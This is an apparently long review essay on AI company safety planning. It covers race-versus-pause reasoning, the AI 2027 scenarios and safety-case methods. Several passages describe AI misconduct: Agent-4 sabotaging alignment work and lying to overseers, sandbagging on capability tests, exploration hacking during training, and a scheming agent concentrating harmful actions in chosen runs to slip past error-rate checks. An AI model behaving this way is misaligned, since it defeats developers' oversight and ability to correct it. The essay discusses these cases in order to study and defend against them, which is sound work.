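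Greenblatt complained that Bowman's checklist had no clear exit. Clymer's plan has three, so a reader can assess any early step by which exit it makes easier to reach.

### Three rules for the early period

Clymer pictured Magma's leaders turning three knobs. They control how fast Magma builds more capable systems, how it divides safety work between present systems and preparation for later ones, and what it prepares. He suggested a setting for each, to use until AI has made Magma's AI software research more than three times as fast:

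1. Scale at roughly the maximum speed. Safety work should not slow progress by more than about 5 percent.
2. Spend most safety resources on preparation.
3. Devote most of the preparation to raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and preparing extreme security.

Clymer chose the preparations partly by how much an early start would help. Security against the most capable states ranks high because Magma would need government agencies to test its defences, and they cannot join at the last minute. AI-assisted safety research ranks high because so much of the work may happen in a short time. If AI makes research ten times as fast, eight months would produce more than six years of progress. He thought much of this AI labour would be wasted at present, because very few people had thought deeply about how to check whether an AI doing research can be trusted.

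Warning the public takes less preparation. He thought AI companies should say that wildly superhuman AI might arrive within four years and could overpower humanity, and he knew of none that said so clearly.

An early start helps less with defending the rest of society against dangerous AI. Magma could still seek customers in sensitive areas, such as governments that want AI advice, so that a responsible developer supplies them. One commenter liked the idea but doubted that Magma could easily gain a share of a market like software for electricity grids.

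### Is it right to race first?

Clymer acknowledged that his first rule sounds reckless, but defended it by comparing the risks and benefits of scaling as capabilities grow. Early systems can do relatively little harm. Even at a threefold speed-up, he expected the main danger to be that they accelerate other people's AI research. Later the risks rise and the benefits fall, until slowing down becomes worthwhile.

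This argument has all five elements of a decision walk-through. Magma uses its own research speed to decide whether to scale or slow down. Clymer compared the results, recommended scaling and said what should make Magma reconsider. He admitted the figure of three was fairly arbitrary.

Another reason to postpone a slowdown is that the same lead can yield more safety research later. A company that uses a six-month lead today gets six months of research at the ordinary pace. If it keeps the lead until AI has tripled the speed of safety research, it gets the equivalent of eighteen months.

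But the lead has to last until then. Suppose that Magma will later face the invented decision, where the risk is 4 percent if it deploys at once, 2 percent if it first does six months of safety work, and 6 percent if the rival deploys first. Before that, Magma has a weaker system with a 0.1 percent risk, which a six-month delay would halve. If Magma goes at full speed with the weaker system, the rival will have only a 20 percent chance of deploying first if Magma waits at the later decision. Waiting is then the safer choice, and Magma's total risk is about 2.9 percent. If Magma delays the weaker system, its lead shrinks and the rival's chance rises to 60 percent. Magma should then deploy at once when the later decision comes, for a total risk of about 4.05 percent.

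Full speed is much better on these numbers. But if the rival sees Magma racing and speeds up too, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears once the rival's chance of deploying first reaches about 49 percent. Beyond that, Magma has taken the extra early risk without a net benefit. So the case for racing depends mainly on how rivals respond, even if everyone agrees that early systems are fairly safe.

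Racing also leaves Magma less time to prepare. Government agencies will not test defences three times as fast just because Magma's software research has sped up, so a company that reaches dangerous capabilities six months earlier may have six months less to secure them. It is also hard to measure whether a company has reached the threshold, as Anthropic found with its own threshold for automated research. Faster algorithms are only one source of progress, so a company could pass a threefold speedup by one measure and not by another.

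In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, a senior figure at OpenAI, made a judgment with the same structure as Clymer's rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He treated maximum speed as something that might be acceptable for a while, but not after that. The quoted sentence doesn't give a threshold or a date for slowing down, though.

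### What Clymer left to an appendix

The finished system in the invented decision is dangerous enough that it presumably belongs to the period after research has sped up, which Clymer's three rules do not cover. He left that period to an appendix because he found it hard to state rules for choices that depend on so many factors, such as how willing others are to coordinate and whether slowing down would make Magma's advocacy more credible.

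He thought Magma's position in the race was perhaps the most important factor in whether it should give up its lead. If Magma is among the leaders, it may gain a lot by staying in the race. If it is lagging, its influence is probably greatest around the time AI overtakes the top experts, and it might spend more on safety while it still has that influence.

One commenter preferred pausing just before AI overtakes the top experts rather than just after. Another wanted Magma to develop AI advisers with good judgment well before it handed over its research, because AI might learn the objective parts of research long before the subjective ones.

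A third commenter guessed that if the leading company announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, shut itself down and asked everyone else to stop, there might be a 15 percent chance that the major actors would listen. The commenter expected others to ignore a company that did the same when it was not in the lead. This raised the uncomfortable question of whether to help the most conscientious company get ahead. Somebody replied that, in any case, a company should spend all its remaining assets on safety rather than simply shut down.

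In the invented decision, if Magma gives up its lead, the rival normally deploys first, which carries a 6 percent risk. Suppose Magma's sacrifice has a probability p of producing a pause long enough to finish the safety work, which would lower the risk to 2 percent. The average risk, in percent, is then 6 − 4p. If p is 15 percent, as the commenter guesses, the risk is 5.4 percent, so Magma would do better to deploy, at a risk of 4 percent. The sacrifice matches deploying only if p is 50 percent. If the rival is slow and waiting carries a 2.8 percent risk, p would have to be 80 percent for the sacrifice to match waiting.

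Self-destruction could also work without a pause. If Magma gave its safety research to the rival and this lowered the rival's risk below 4 percent, self-destructing would be better than deploying. Magma therefore needs to know whether the rival would use the research, which is a narrower question than whether the world would listen.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

Clymer described the later choices in general terms. Three months later, *AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Lifland and colleagues, put one of those choices into a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain.

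By September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. It runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company:

- When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though they had been using effort to sabotage the work.
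- Tools that read Agent-4's internal state show it thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during tasks that have nothing to do with either.
- Experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that OpenBrain could not reliably detect or remove scheming if it were there.

None of this is proof, because the tools raise false alarms and the experiments show only what OpenBrain could miss. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to manage the project jointly.

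Concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The safety team had earlier proposed going back to Agent-3 and using it to design a more transparent system. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The government could protect the lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

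AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the fictional developer OpenBrain continues development and humans lose control. In the "slowdown" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

Even then, OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down immediately. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they must message one another in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers then question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and obtain enough evidence for a shutdown. This is a sensible policy under uncertainty, because a limited restriction gives the committee the information it needs to decide on a shutdown, which is more disruptive.

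The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead. Its replacement system speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, and DeepCent has caught up by December. The good ending therefore relies on government action that no company could take by itself. The President has meanwhile used emergency powers to transfer computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 percent, compared with about 10 percent for DeepCent.

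### What the story predicts and what it recommends

AI 2027 aims for predictive accuracy. Its authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, but they say that slowing down is better than racing. They therefore recommend the committee's vote to slow down, but not everything that follows it.

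Unlike the committee, readers of the story know that Agent-4 is misaligned. If the warnings were false alarms, OpenBrain would give up its lead for nothing by slowing down. To draw advice from the scenario, one has to ask how likely misalignment must be to justify slowing down. Suppose that continuing leads to catastrophe if and only if Agent-4 is misaligned, while slowing down carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe because DeepCent could catch up. The committee should then slow down if it thinks misalignment is more than 20 percent likely. Circumstantial evidence can be enough to pass that threshold, so the executives do not answer the researchers by calling the evidence inconclusive.

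A reader objected that a system as clever as Agent-4 would not let the committee lock its memory. One author called this a good objection and answered that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at corporate politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of the decision.

The result also depends on the length of the lead. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain. The group noted that by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. With a one-month lead, the October that OpenBrain spends training a safer system would be enough time for its competitors to catch up.

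### Rehearsing the decision

About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. In these exercises, people play governments, companies or AI systems and make their decisions as a crisis unfolds. The authors wrote that their research and the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an in-person exercise with a dozen people that followed the pace of *AI 2027*. Two played the US President and his chief of staff, another represented the whole AI safety field, and the writer played a rogue AI. An exercise like this can correct a weakness of written plans, because someone else plays the rival and may do something the developer's player did not expect.

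The research organisation RAND has run a more formal series called the Day After AGI exercises. Participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council and respond to a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a sign that transformative AI is approaching. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The players work out what the events mean for national security, consider courses of action that their staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the President.

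The exercise format includes most of a decision walk-through, from a named decision-maker to a choice among options. RAND reported on four runs of one exercise, and repetition helps because a single group's choice may depend more on its members than on the problem. But RAND's players advise a president, so a board deciding whether to release its own system would need a different exercise.

### How much will, how much time

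Clymer and the authors of *AI 2027* each assumed a particular political situation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, made the situation itself the starting point. He sorted plans by how much political will there is to reduce the risk and how much lead time this provides for safety work. The times are approximate:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
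|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little lead time, and limited computing power |

Plan E covers situations with even less will. Karnofsky's Magma, with its lead of six months to two years, falls between Plans B and C. Hobbhahn's imagined company, which would accept a three-month delay, fits Plan C.

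A developer has to find out which situation it is in and choose a plan from this list that fits, though it can also try to bring about a better situation. A recommendation that suits one situation may be useless in another. For example, ten years of slow, careful research is good advice for governments that can enforce a treaty, but not for a team that cannot stop its own employer from scaling.

Even within Plan C, the answer can depend on the length of the developer's lead. Suppose that in the invented decision the rival will deploy as soon as it catches up, and that safety work lowers the risk steadily from 4 to 2 percent over six months. With a nine-month lead, the developer can finish the work and deploy at 2 percent. With a two-month lead, it should work for two months and deploy at about 3.3 percent. In Plan D, the company deploys immediately whatever the safety team thinks, so the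 team can only look for ways to lower the 4 percent risk without delaying deployment.

### A plan for governments

Kokotajlo's group wanted to use scenarios for advice as well as prediction. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains how to test a policy proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The group thought that many proposals fail this test, and that attempting it shows where they need improvement.

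AI Futures Project published its own proposal, *AI 2040*, in 2026. It is subtitled "Plan A", and the group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries make a verified deal that prohibits the rapid progress automated AI research would otherwise bring and requires complete transparency about research.

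Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. A reader who admired the scenario objected that it assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and its connection with China much as the AI safety community does. The reader also thought it omitted an option that would appeal to politicians, a US government takeover of the AI companies. If a takeover is realistic, it affects a developer's choices too, because a company might be racing for a lead it will not be allowed to keep.

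Branching scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations also focus on decision points for policymakers. A company still needs to know what to do if governments don't act.

### When to spend a short lead

A supplement to *AI 2040* deals with that case by giving a roadmap for a company in Plan C. The "Ryan and Thomas" who wrote it are apparently Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the six authors whom the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists for the scenario. They labelled the roadmap a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises and reorganises it.

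The roadmap is for a responsible leading company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company's leaders would accept a delay of several months but lean towards proceeding. Like Clymer's plan, the roadmap begins with a preparation phase that is expected to end at about a threefold speed-up, although it measures the speed-up in research labour. The company then uses AI for safety research while it continues to scale.

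By default, the company should pause once its systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, provided that people could also make them trustworthy. It should spend most of its remaining lead on making them trustworthy, then deliberately hand them management of further AI development, keeping some of the lead in reserve so that the systems can proceed safely.

The company pauses this late because more capable AI does more safety research in each month of the pause. According to the summary, this relies on an unstated assumption that the company can keep the risk relatively low until then. Clymer's advice to race first relies on the same kind of assumption, but the systems in this plan are far more capable, so an error would do more harm.

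The authors also explain what should change the timing:

| Pause earlier if | Continue further if |
|---|---|
| The company cannot control its systems up to that level | More capable AI would speed up safety research, and people could still check the results |
| Its lead is large enough to pause now and again later | It has a method that it is confident will prevent scheming in stronger systems |
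| Foreign rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods | It plans a way out that requires stronger AI |
| | The company will not stop, and its safety team needs better AI to finish basic work |

The condition about theft matters because if a rival depends on leaks from the leader, slowing the leader also slows the rival, and the leader loses almost nothing by delaying. The company should then go only as fast as the rival would without the leaks. In the invented decision, the chance that the rival deploys first depends partly on how much it can steal from the developer.

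This account covers the later decisions much more fully than Clymer's appendix. It says the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because a company in Plan C has so little time. It predicts that real companies will do worse, probably passing the important thresholds without stopping, trying for too long to keep people in charge, and gradually losing control of the work as people become too slow to follow it.

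They also considered letting competitors overtake the company, which Clymer called self-destruction. They doubted that any chief executive would choose it, but thought it quite plausible that people would later see it as the obviously correct moral choice. They warned that a company looking for an excuse to stay in the race might tell itself that competitors would never use its safety research.

The roadmap gives less detail about what happens after the handover. The AI systems might share a cheap alignment method with everyone, outpace all competitors, or help obtain regulation that stops those competitors. They might also sabotage competitors, and the roadmap includes a version in which the leading company takes over the world. Clymer made preventing a takeover by people part of Magma's objective, so his Magma would have to treat this outcome as a failure even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

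### The missing company playbook

Clymer wrote in January 2025 that, as far as he was aware, AI companies generally had no concrete plans for extreme risks. The closest he knew of were *The Checklist*, some OpenAI documents from 2022 and the safety frameworks. Neither his own playbook nor the later ones state any company's official policy.

Outside researchers do not share companies' reasons for secrecy, but they also do not know how large a company's lead is or what its unreleased systems can do. Someone inside the company would have to add those details before its leaders could use a plan like the Plan C roadmap.

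## What a safety case is and how one is built

In several hazardous industries, the company that runs a system has to write a safety case, a document that explains why the system is safe enough. The company has to write it because it knows more about the system than anyone outside. A nuclear operator, for example, argues to its regulator that a reactor is acceptably safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Companies now also use it for offshore installations, aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles.

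A UK defence standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore applies only to a particular application and environment. For example, a language model that is harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous if it can run programs on a company's network, so a safety case for the chatbot would not cover that use.

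AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, thinks safety cases suit a fast-moving field in which developers take different approaches to safety, because each developer can tailor the argument to its own system. A safety case lets the developer choose its argument, unlike an if-then commitment, but the developer has to persuade someone else that the argument works.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

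A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "deploying this model in this way poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the developer breaks it down into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, used two main kinds of argument to connect the levels:

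- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts. For example, a model poses no cyber risk if it poses none through each possible kind of attack. This works only if the list of attacks is complete.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with one that is easier to check. For example, a model is bad at finding security flaws if it fails a set of tests on finding them. This works only if the tests resemble the real task.

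The conditions in these examples are also claims that need their own support. A case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. One defeater for the test results is that a company eager to release its model may have chosen tasks the model does badly on.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to catastrophic risks from AI. The lead author is the same Josh Clymer who later wrote the Magma playbook. They proposed six steps:

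1. Describe the whole system the developer wants to deploy, including its models, other software and human staff, and the setting it will work in.
2. Turn "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can retrain the model will follow the terms of service.
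4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as a model together with the filter that monitors its outputs.
5. Argue that each part is unlikely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The last step matters because a large AI service may run millions of copies of a model, which could together do damage even if no single copy could.

The developer writes the case, and an evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, judges it. The case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1 percent as an example and wanted lower thresholds for worse catastrophes. Such a threshold applies to one system for one period, so ten independent systems, each at 0.1 percent, would together carry a risk of about 1 percent.

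They also recommended that evaluators read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, as a court hears both prosecution and defence. A developer that has spent months building a favourable argument is badly placed to find its flaws.

### Four kinds of argument

A developer can argue that its system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues called this an inability argument. Experts work out how someone could use the system to cause a catastrophe and design tasks it would have to complete to do so. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained on them. The developer must also argue that the experts are about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous uses, which is hard because outsiders may build better tools around the model than the testers did.

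In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might be able to do harm without external safeguards, and argues that those safeguards would prevent it.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that a system could cause a catastrophe but will not. The developer tests the system's behaviour in many circumstances and argues that it will behave the same way once deployed. This could be wrong if the system behaves differently on rare inputs that never came up in testing, or if, like the model Karnofsky feared Magma might train, it behaves well only until it has a good opportunity not to. Clymer and colleagues suggested showing that the system is not waiting for such an opportunity, or finding out from its internal state whether it regards its actions as harmless. They expected either approach to need fundamental research advances.

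Finally, the developer may rely on an AI adviser that judges the system safe, an argument Clymer and colleagues called deference. The adviser's judgments must be at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, and the adviser must consistently give its honest judgment. The developer therefore has to make a convincing trustworthiness argument for the adviser before it can use deference.

They expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument in this order as AI becomes more powerful. They also rated each of sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use it, how much confidence it could provide and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None of the arguments got full marks on all three criteria.

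### From a claim about cyberattacks to a test result

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument. It shows how a developer would connect results to a claim about safety, but contains no results for a real model.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template first separates conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, from novel attacks. The argument about conventional attacks runs as follows:

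| Level | Claim | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | The model would not make attackers significantly more capable of conventional attacks | Some methods of attack are secret, so the developer may not know about them |
| Risk model | The model cannot help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | The developer may have missed an easier route to harm |
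| Test tasks | The model cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level on exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws | The developer may have chosen tasks the model does badly |
| Result | In a particular test, the model's score stayed below the apprentice's level | The testers may not have brought out everything the model can do |

The developer looks for the easiest ways someone could cause unacceptable harm. If the model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones either.

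The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them by checking the string. To set the pass mark, the developer measures how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Experiments with real people are the best way to measure this, although volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would.

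The developer then runs some tests in which people work on the exercises by chatting with the model, and others in which the model works as an agent, with software that lets it take actions by itself. The developer needs both because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by asking the model for advice.

For sophisticated attackers, the template requires testers to keep improving their prompts and the model's tools until they know of nothing that would predictably raise the score by much. A model could also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the test. Training it on correct solutions should reveal hidden abilities, but may fail if the solutions are poor. A state might also have a private collection of security flaws and train the model better than the developer can. Goemans and colleagues suggested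 setting the pass mark low enough to allow for this.

Tests cannot cover attacks nobody has thought of, so the developer also has to show that it will monitor how people use the model, revise the case if new threats appear and take the model offline quickly if necessary. The authors named two weaknesses in this part of the argument. The harm may happen faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product it is selling. The top claim therefore depends partly on what the company will do after release, however badly its model does in the tests.

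The authors assumed that someone else had already decided how much cyber risk is acceptable, taking the benefits of AI into account. They stated the threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably compare test results with a numerical threshold.

### When a system could do harm

If a model can do what the cyber template rules out, its developer needs a different argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI agent, somewhat better than humans, that does AI research inside the company that built it. They focused on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. People could not reliably catch this by reading the agent's work, because they might not understand it well enough.

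They proposed training the agent through debates between two AI players. One player breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Human judgment, or an AI simulation of it, settles only a small claim at the end. The designers want rules under which no strategy beats honesty for either player, where honesty means only giving correct answers. Once deployed, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

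The case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. In this setting, that many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Goemans and colleagues relied mainly on test results, while Buhl and colleagues relied mainly on a theory about what training does to a model and marked where they had nothing to support it.

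Two of the gaps concern the first claim. A model might deliberately avoid trying some strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues assumed that this was the main way training could produce the wrong result, but they described the assumption as mostly a hunch and left the space for evidence blank. The case also requires a guarantee that the model has not engaged in exploration hacking. They did not know how to obtain one and called this a major gap, though they listed several ideas, such as training a second model to predict how much the first would gain from trying something new.

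They left another gap in the support for the second claim. The debate can only approximate an enormous calculation that would examine every possible argument and counterargument, so they had to assume that small changes in the probabilities would not change the answer. This gap may matter less for safety because, under the debate rules they had in mind, a question that breaks the assumption gets no answer. That makes the system less useful but does not produce a false result.

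The fourth claim needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1 percent of them are harmful, and sabotage takes ten harmful actions in a single run. If the harmful actions are independent errors, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could take no harmful actions in nine runs out of ten and all ten in the other. Its average error rate would still be 0.1 percent, and it would succeed in a tenth of its runs. The developer therefore has to limit the errors in each run. Resetting the data centre does not do this by itself, because the agent could choose at random when to misbehave.

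Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. The sketch is useful mainly as a list of research problems, and it became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research programme.

### How much confidence a case deserves

A safety case usually presents its top claim as true, but someone deciding whether to deploy a system also needs to know how likely the argument is to be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using the cyber template. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which assesses the logic, the evidence and the remaining doubts before anyone assigns a probability to the claim.

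One fragment of the case has seven components, all of which have to hold. Being 95 percent confident in the fragment's conclusion requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If confidence in each component is only 95 percent, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70 percent. Confidence in a case with fifty components would also be about 70 percent, even with 99.3 percent confidence in each component.

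Separate arguments for the same claim can strengthen a safety case. If two arguments each have an 80 percent chance of being sound and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 percent. However, different arguments often rely on the same tests. In the cyber template, one set of training results helps show both that the testers tried hard enough and that the model was not sandbagging, so a flaw in that training would weaken both claims.

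Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's reasons, with language models as the experts. Using models makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but they may all share the same error. The researchers found numerical estimates hard to justify, though they thought that making them improved the case.

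Confidence in a safety case is different from the risk the case claims. Suppose a developer argues that its system carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, and an evaluator is 95 percent confident in the argument but thinks the risk could be 2 percent if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.2 percent. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the developer may reduce the overall risk more by checking its reasoning than by making the system slightly safer.

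Barrett and colleagues recommended that outsiders look for the flaws. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review that did this for Google DeepMind's case that an AI system was incapable of scheming. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They found that the top claim was too vague and that it was unclear which decision the case was supposed to inform. The case claimed that the system lacked dangerous capabilities altogether, but the tests measured its behaviour on particular tasks. So many doubts were unresolved that the reviewers could not assess the remaining risk or how much confidence the case deserved. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is stricter than the standard for a research exercise.

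### Keeping a case up to date

A case can become wrong even if nobody made a mistake. New software may make an old model more capable, or attackers may find a use for it that the developer never considered. Safety engineers therefore begin a case early in a system's development and maintain it until the system is out of service.

Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the dynamic safety case, which changes as evidence comes in from the system's use. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the aim is to replace the designers' assumptions about the world with observations of it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires companies to track safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

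The cyber template assumes, for instance, that the developer's testers got nearly as much out of the model as anyone could. The developer could track outsiders' best scores with the model on similar exercises, and reopen the case if those scores beat its own by more than five percentage points. Choosing the indicator in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results later.

An update to a safety case is useful only if the developer can still act on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. Once a company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, so Goemans and colleagues thought the case for such a model might need to cover a much longer period. Clymer and colleagues wanted auditors to keep checking each case and withdraw their approval if new evidence undermined the case.

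### Who asks for a safety case

AISI promotes safety cases but has no regulation to enforce. In 2024 it began working with AI companies and outside researchers to sketch cases for systems more advanced than any that existed. It wanted to learn which evidence was missing well before anyone had to rely on a full case, and did not expect high-confidence results. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggested that developers use safety cases to carry out the plans in their frontier safety frameworks.

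Google DeepMind already has such a requirement. Its first framework, in May 2024, mentioned a safety case for one of its levels of protection. In February the next year, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the requirement to every critical capability level, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches such a level needs a safety case before the company releases it. If the capability concerns AI research, the company also needs a safety case before it uses the model internally in high-risk ways. A model that reaches only a lower, "tracked" level needs a risk assessment but no safety case.

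Google's own governance bodies decide whether the risk is acceptable, so Google has more control over the outcome than a nuclear operator does. When assessing the risk of misuse, these bodies may consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards. This resembles the marginal-risk clauses in other companies' frameworks.

Anthropic's early plans for AI Safety Level 4 included "affirmative cases". In 2024 it published *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists among the works in this field. The title indicates that the sketches were parts of possible safety cases, not a complete argument for releasing a model.

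OpenAI has also started to use safety cases, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes as a new process. The document requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before outsiders get access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI has also proposed making a safety case before it trains a new model. A case made that early has to rely on predictions about the model and on the safeguards around its training, because there is no finished model to test.

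In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a Model Report, a close equivalent of a safety case. In it, the developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. The developer has to update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if a serious incident undermines the justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

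The developer must give the EU's AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately provides an interim report with the justification. The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept the argument in the report before releasing the model.

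## Whether a safety case can stand in for decision reasoning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all written safety cases, or something close to them, into their plans for more capable models. It is tempting to see the safety case as the formal successor to Karnofsky's reasoning about Magma. The argument for that view has four steps:

1. Developers cannot write detailed criteria in advance for very capable systems.
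2. They must therefore justify each major step when they come to it.
3. A safety case is the disciplined form of that justification.
4. So the safety case takes over the work of the decision walk-through.

### Where fixed tests give out

*The Checklist* gives the best support for this argument. Bowman did not expect that Anthropic could specify in advance which tests a system at AI Safety Level 4 would have to pass. He described that level as roughly near-human autonomy, with a plausible risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would instead promise to write a safety case and set only high-level criteria for approving it.

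Bowman also wanted safety cases for the tests themselves. A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, so Anthropic would have to argue that its tests still catch what they are meant to. He expected much of the company's technical research to have its effect through safety cases, which would influence decisions about security, scaling and deployment. The company would keep a few detailed best-guess cases for different situations, update them often, and choose research projects by how likely they were to fill a gap in them.

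The company's safety teams would build the safety case. A compliance team and a group called Alignment Stress-Testing would then look for weaknesses and give a second sign-off on important decisions. Bowman thought the stress-testers' role would be difficult because they have to stay close enough to the daily work to understand it without doing so much of it that they end up judging themselves. The board, with support from the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners, would approve high-stakes decisions such as releasing a new frontier model. Bowman trusted the board to decide reasonably but thought outsiders would find it hard to see how it had decided. He wrote that the most obvious remedy was to commit to deferring to outside organisations once competent ones existed.

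Anthropic adopted part of this. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes the company's policy that year as calling for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels.

The safety case improves on Karnofsky's nearcasts by specifying how a laboratory result reaches a named body that approves a release. The nearcasts describe nothing like this for Magma, their hypothetical AI company.

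### Safe enough and best

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated research, which supports the claim that nobody can write detailed criteria in advance. But a developer that cannot name the right tests can still say how much risk it will accept, who will decide, and what it would do if a rival were close. The difficulty also returns once the safety case is finished, because people who could not say which tests a system should pass must then judge whether an argument is good enough, when the company already has a product waiting for release.

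The duty to justify each major step also rarely covers the decision to wait. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Nobody proposes that they also explain why it is safe enough to hold a system back. This omission is natural in most industries, where not building something, such as a reactor, harms no one. But Magma had to worry about what others would release while it waited.

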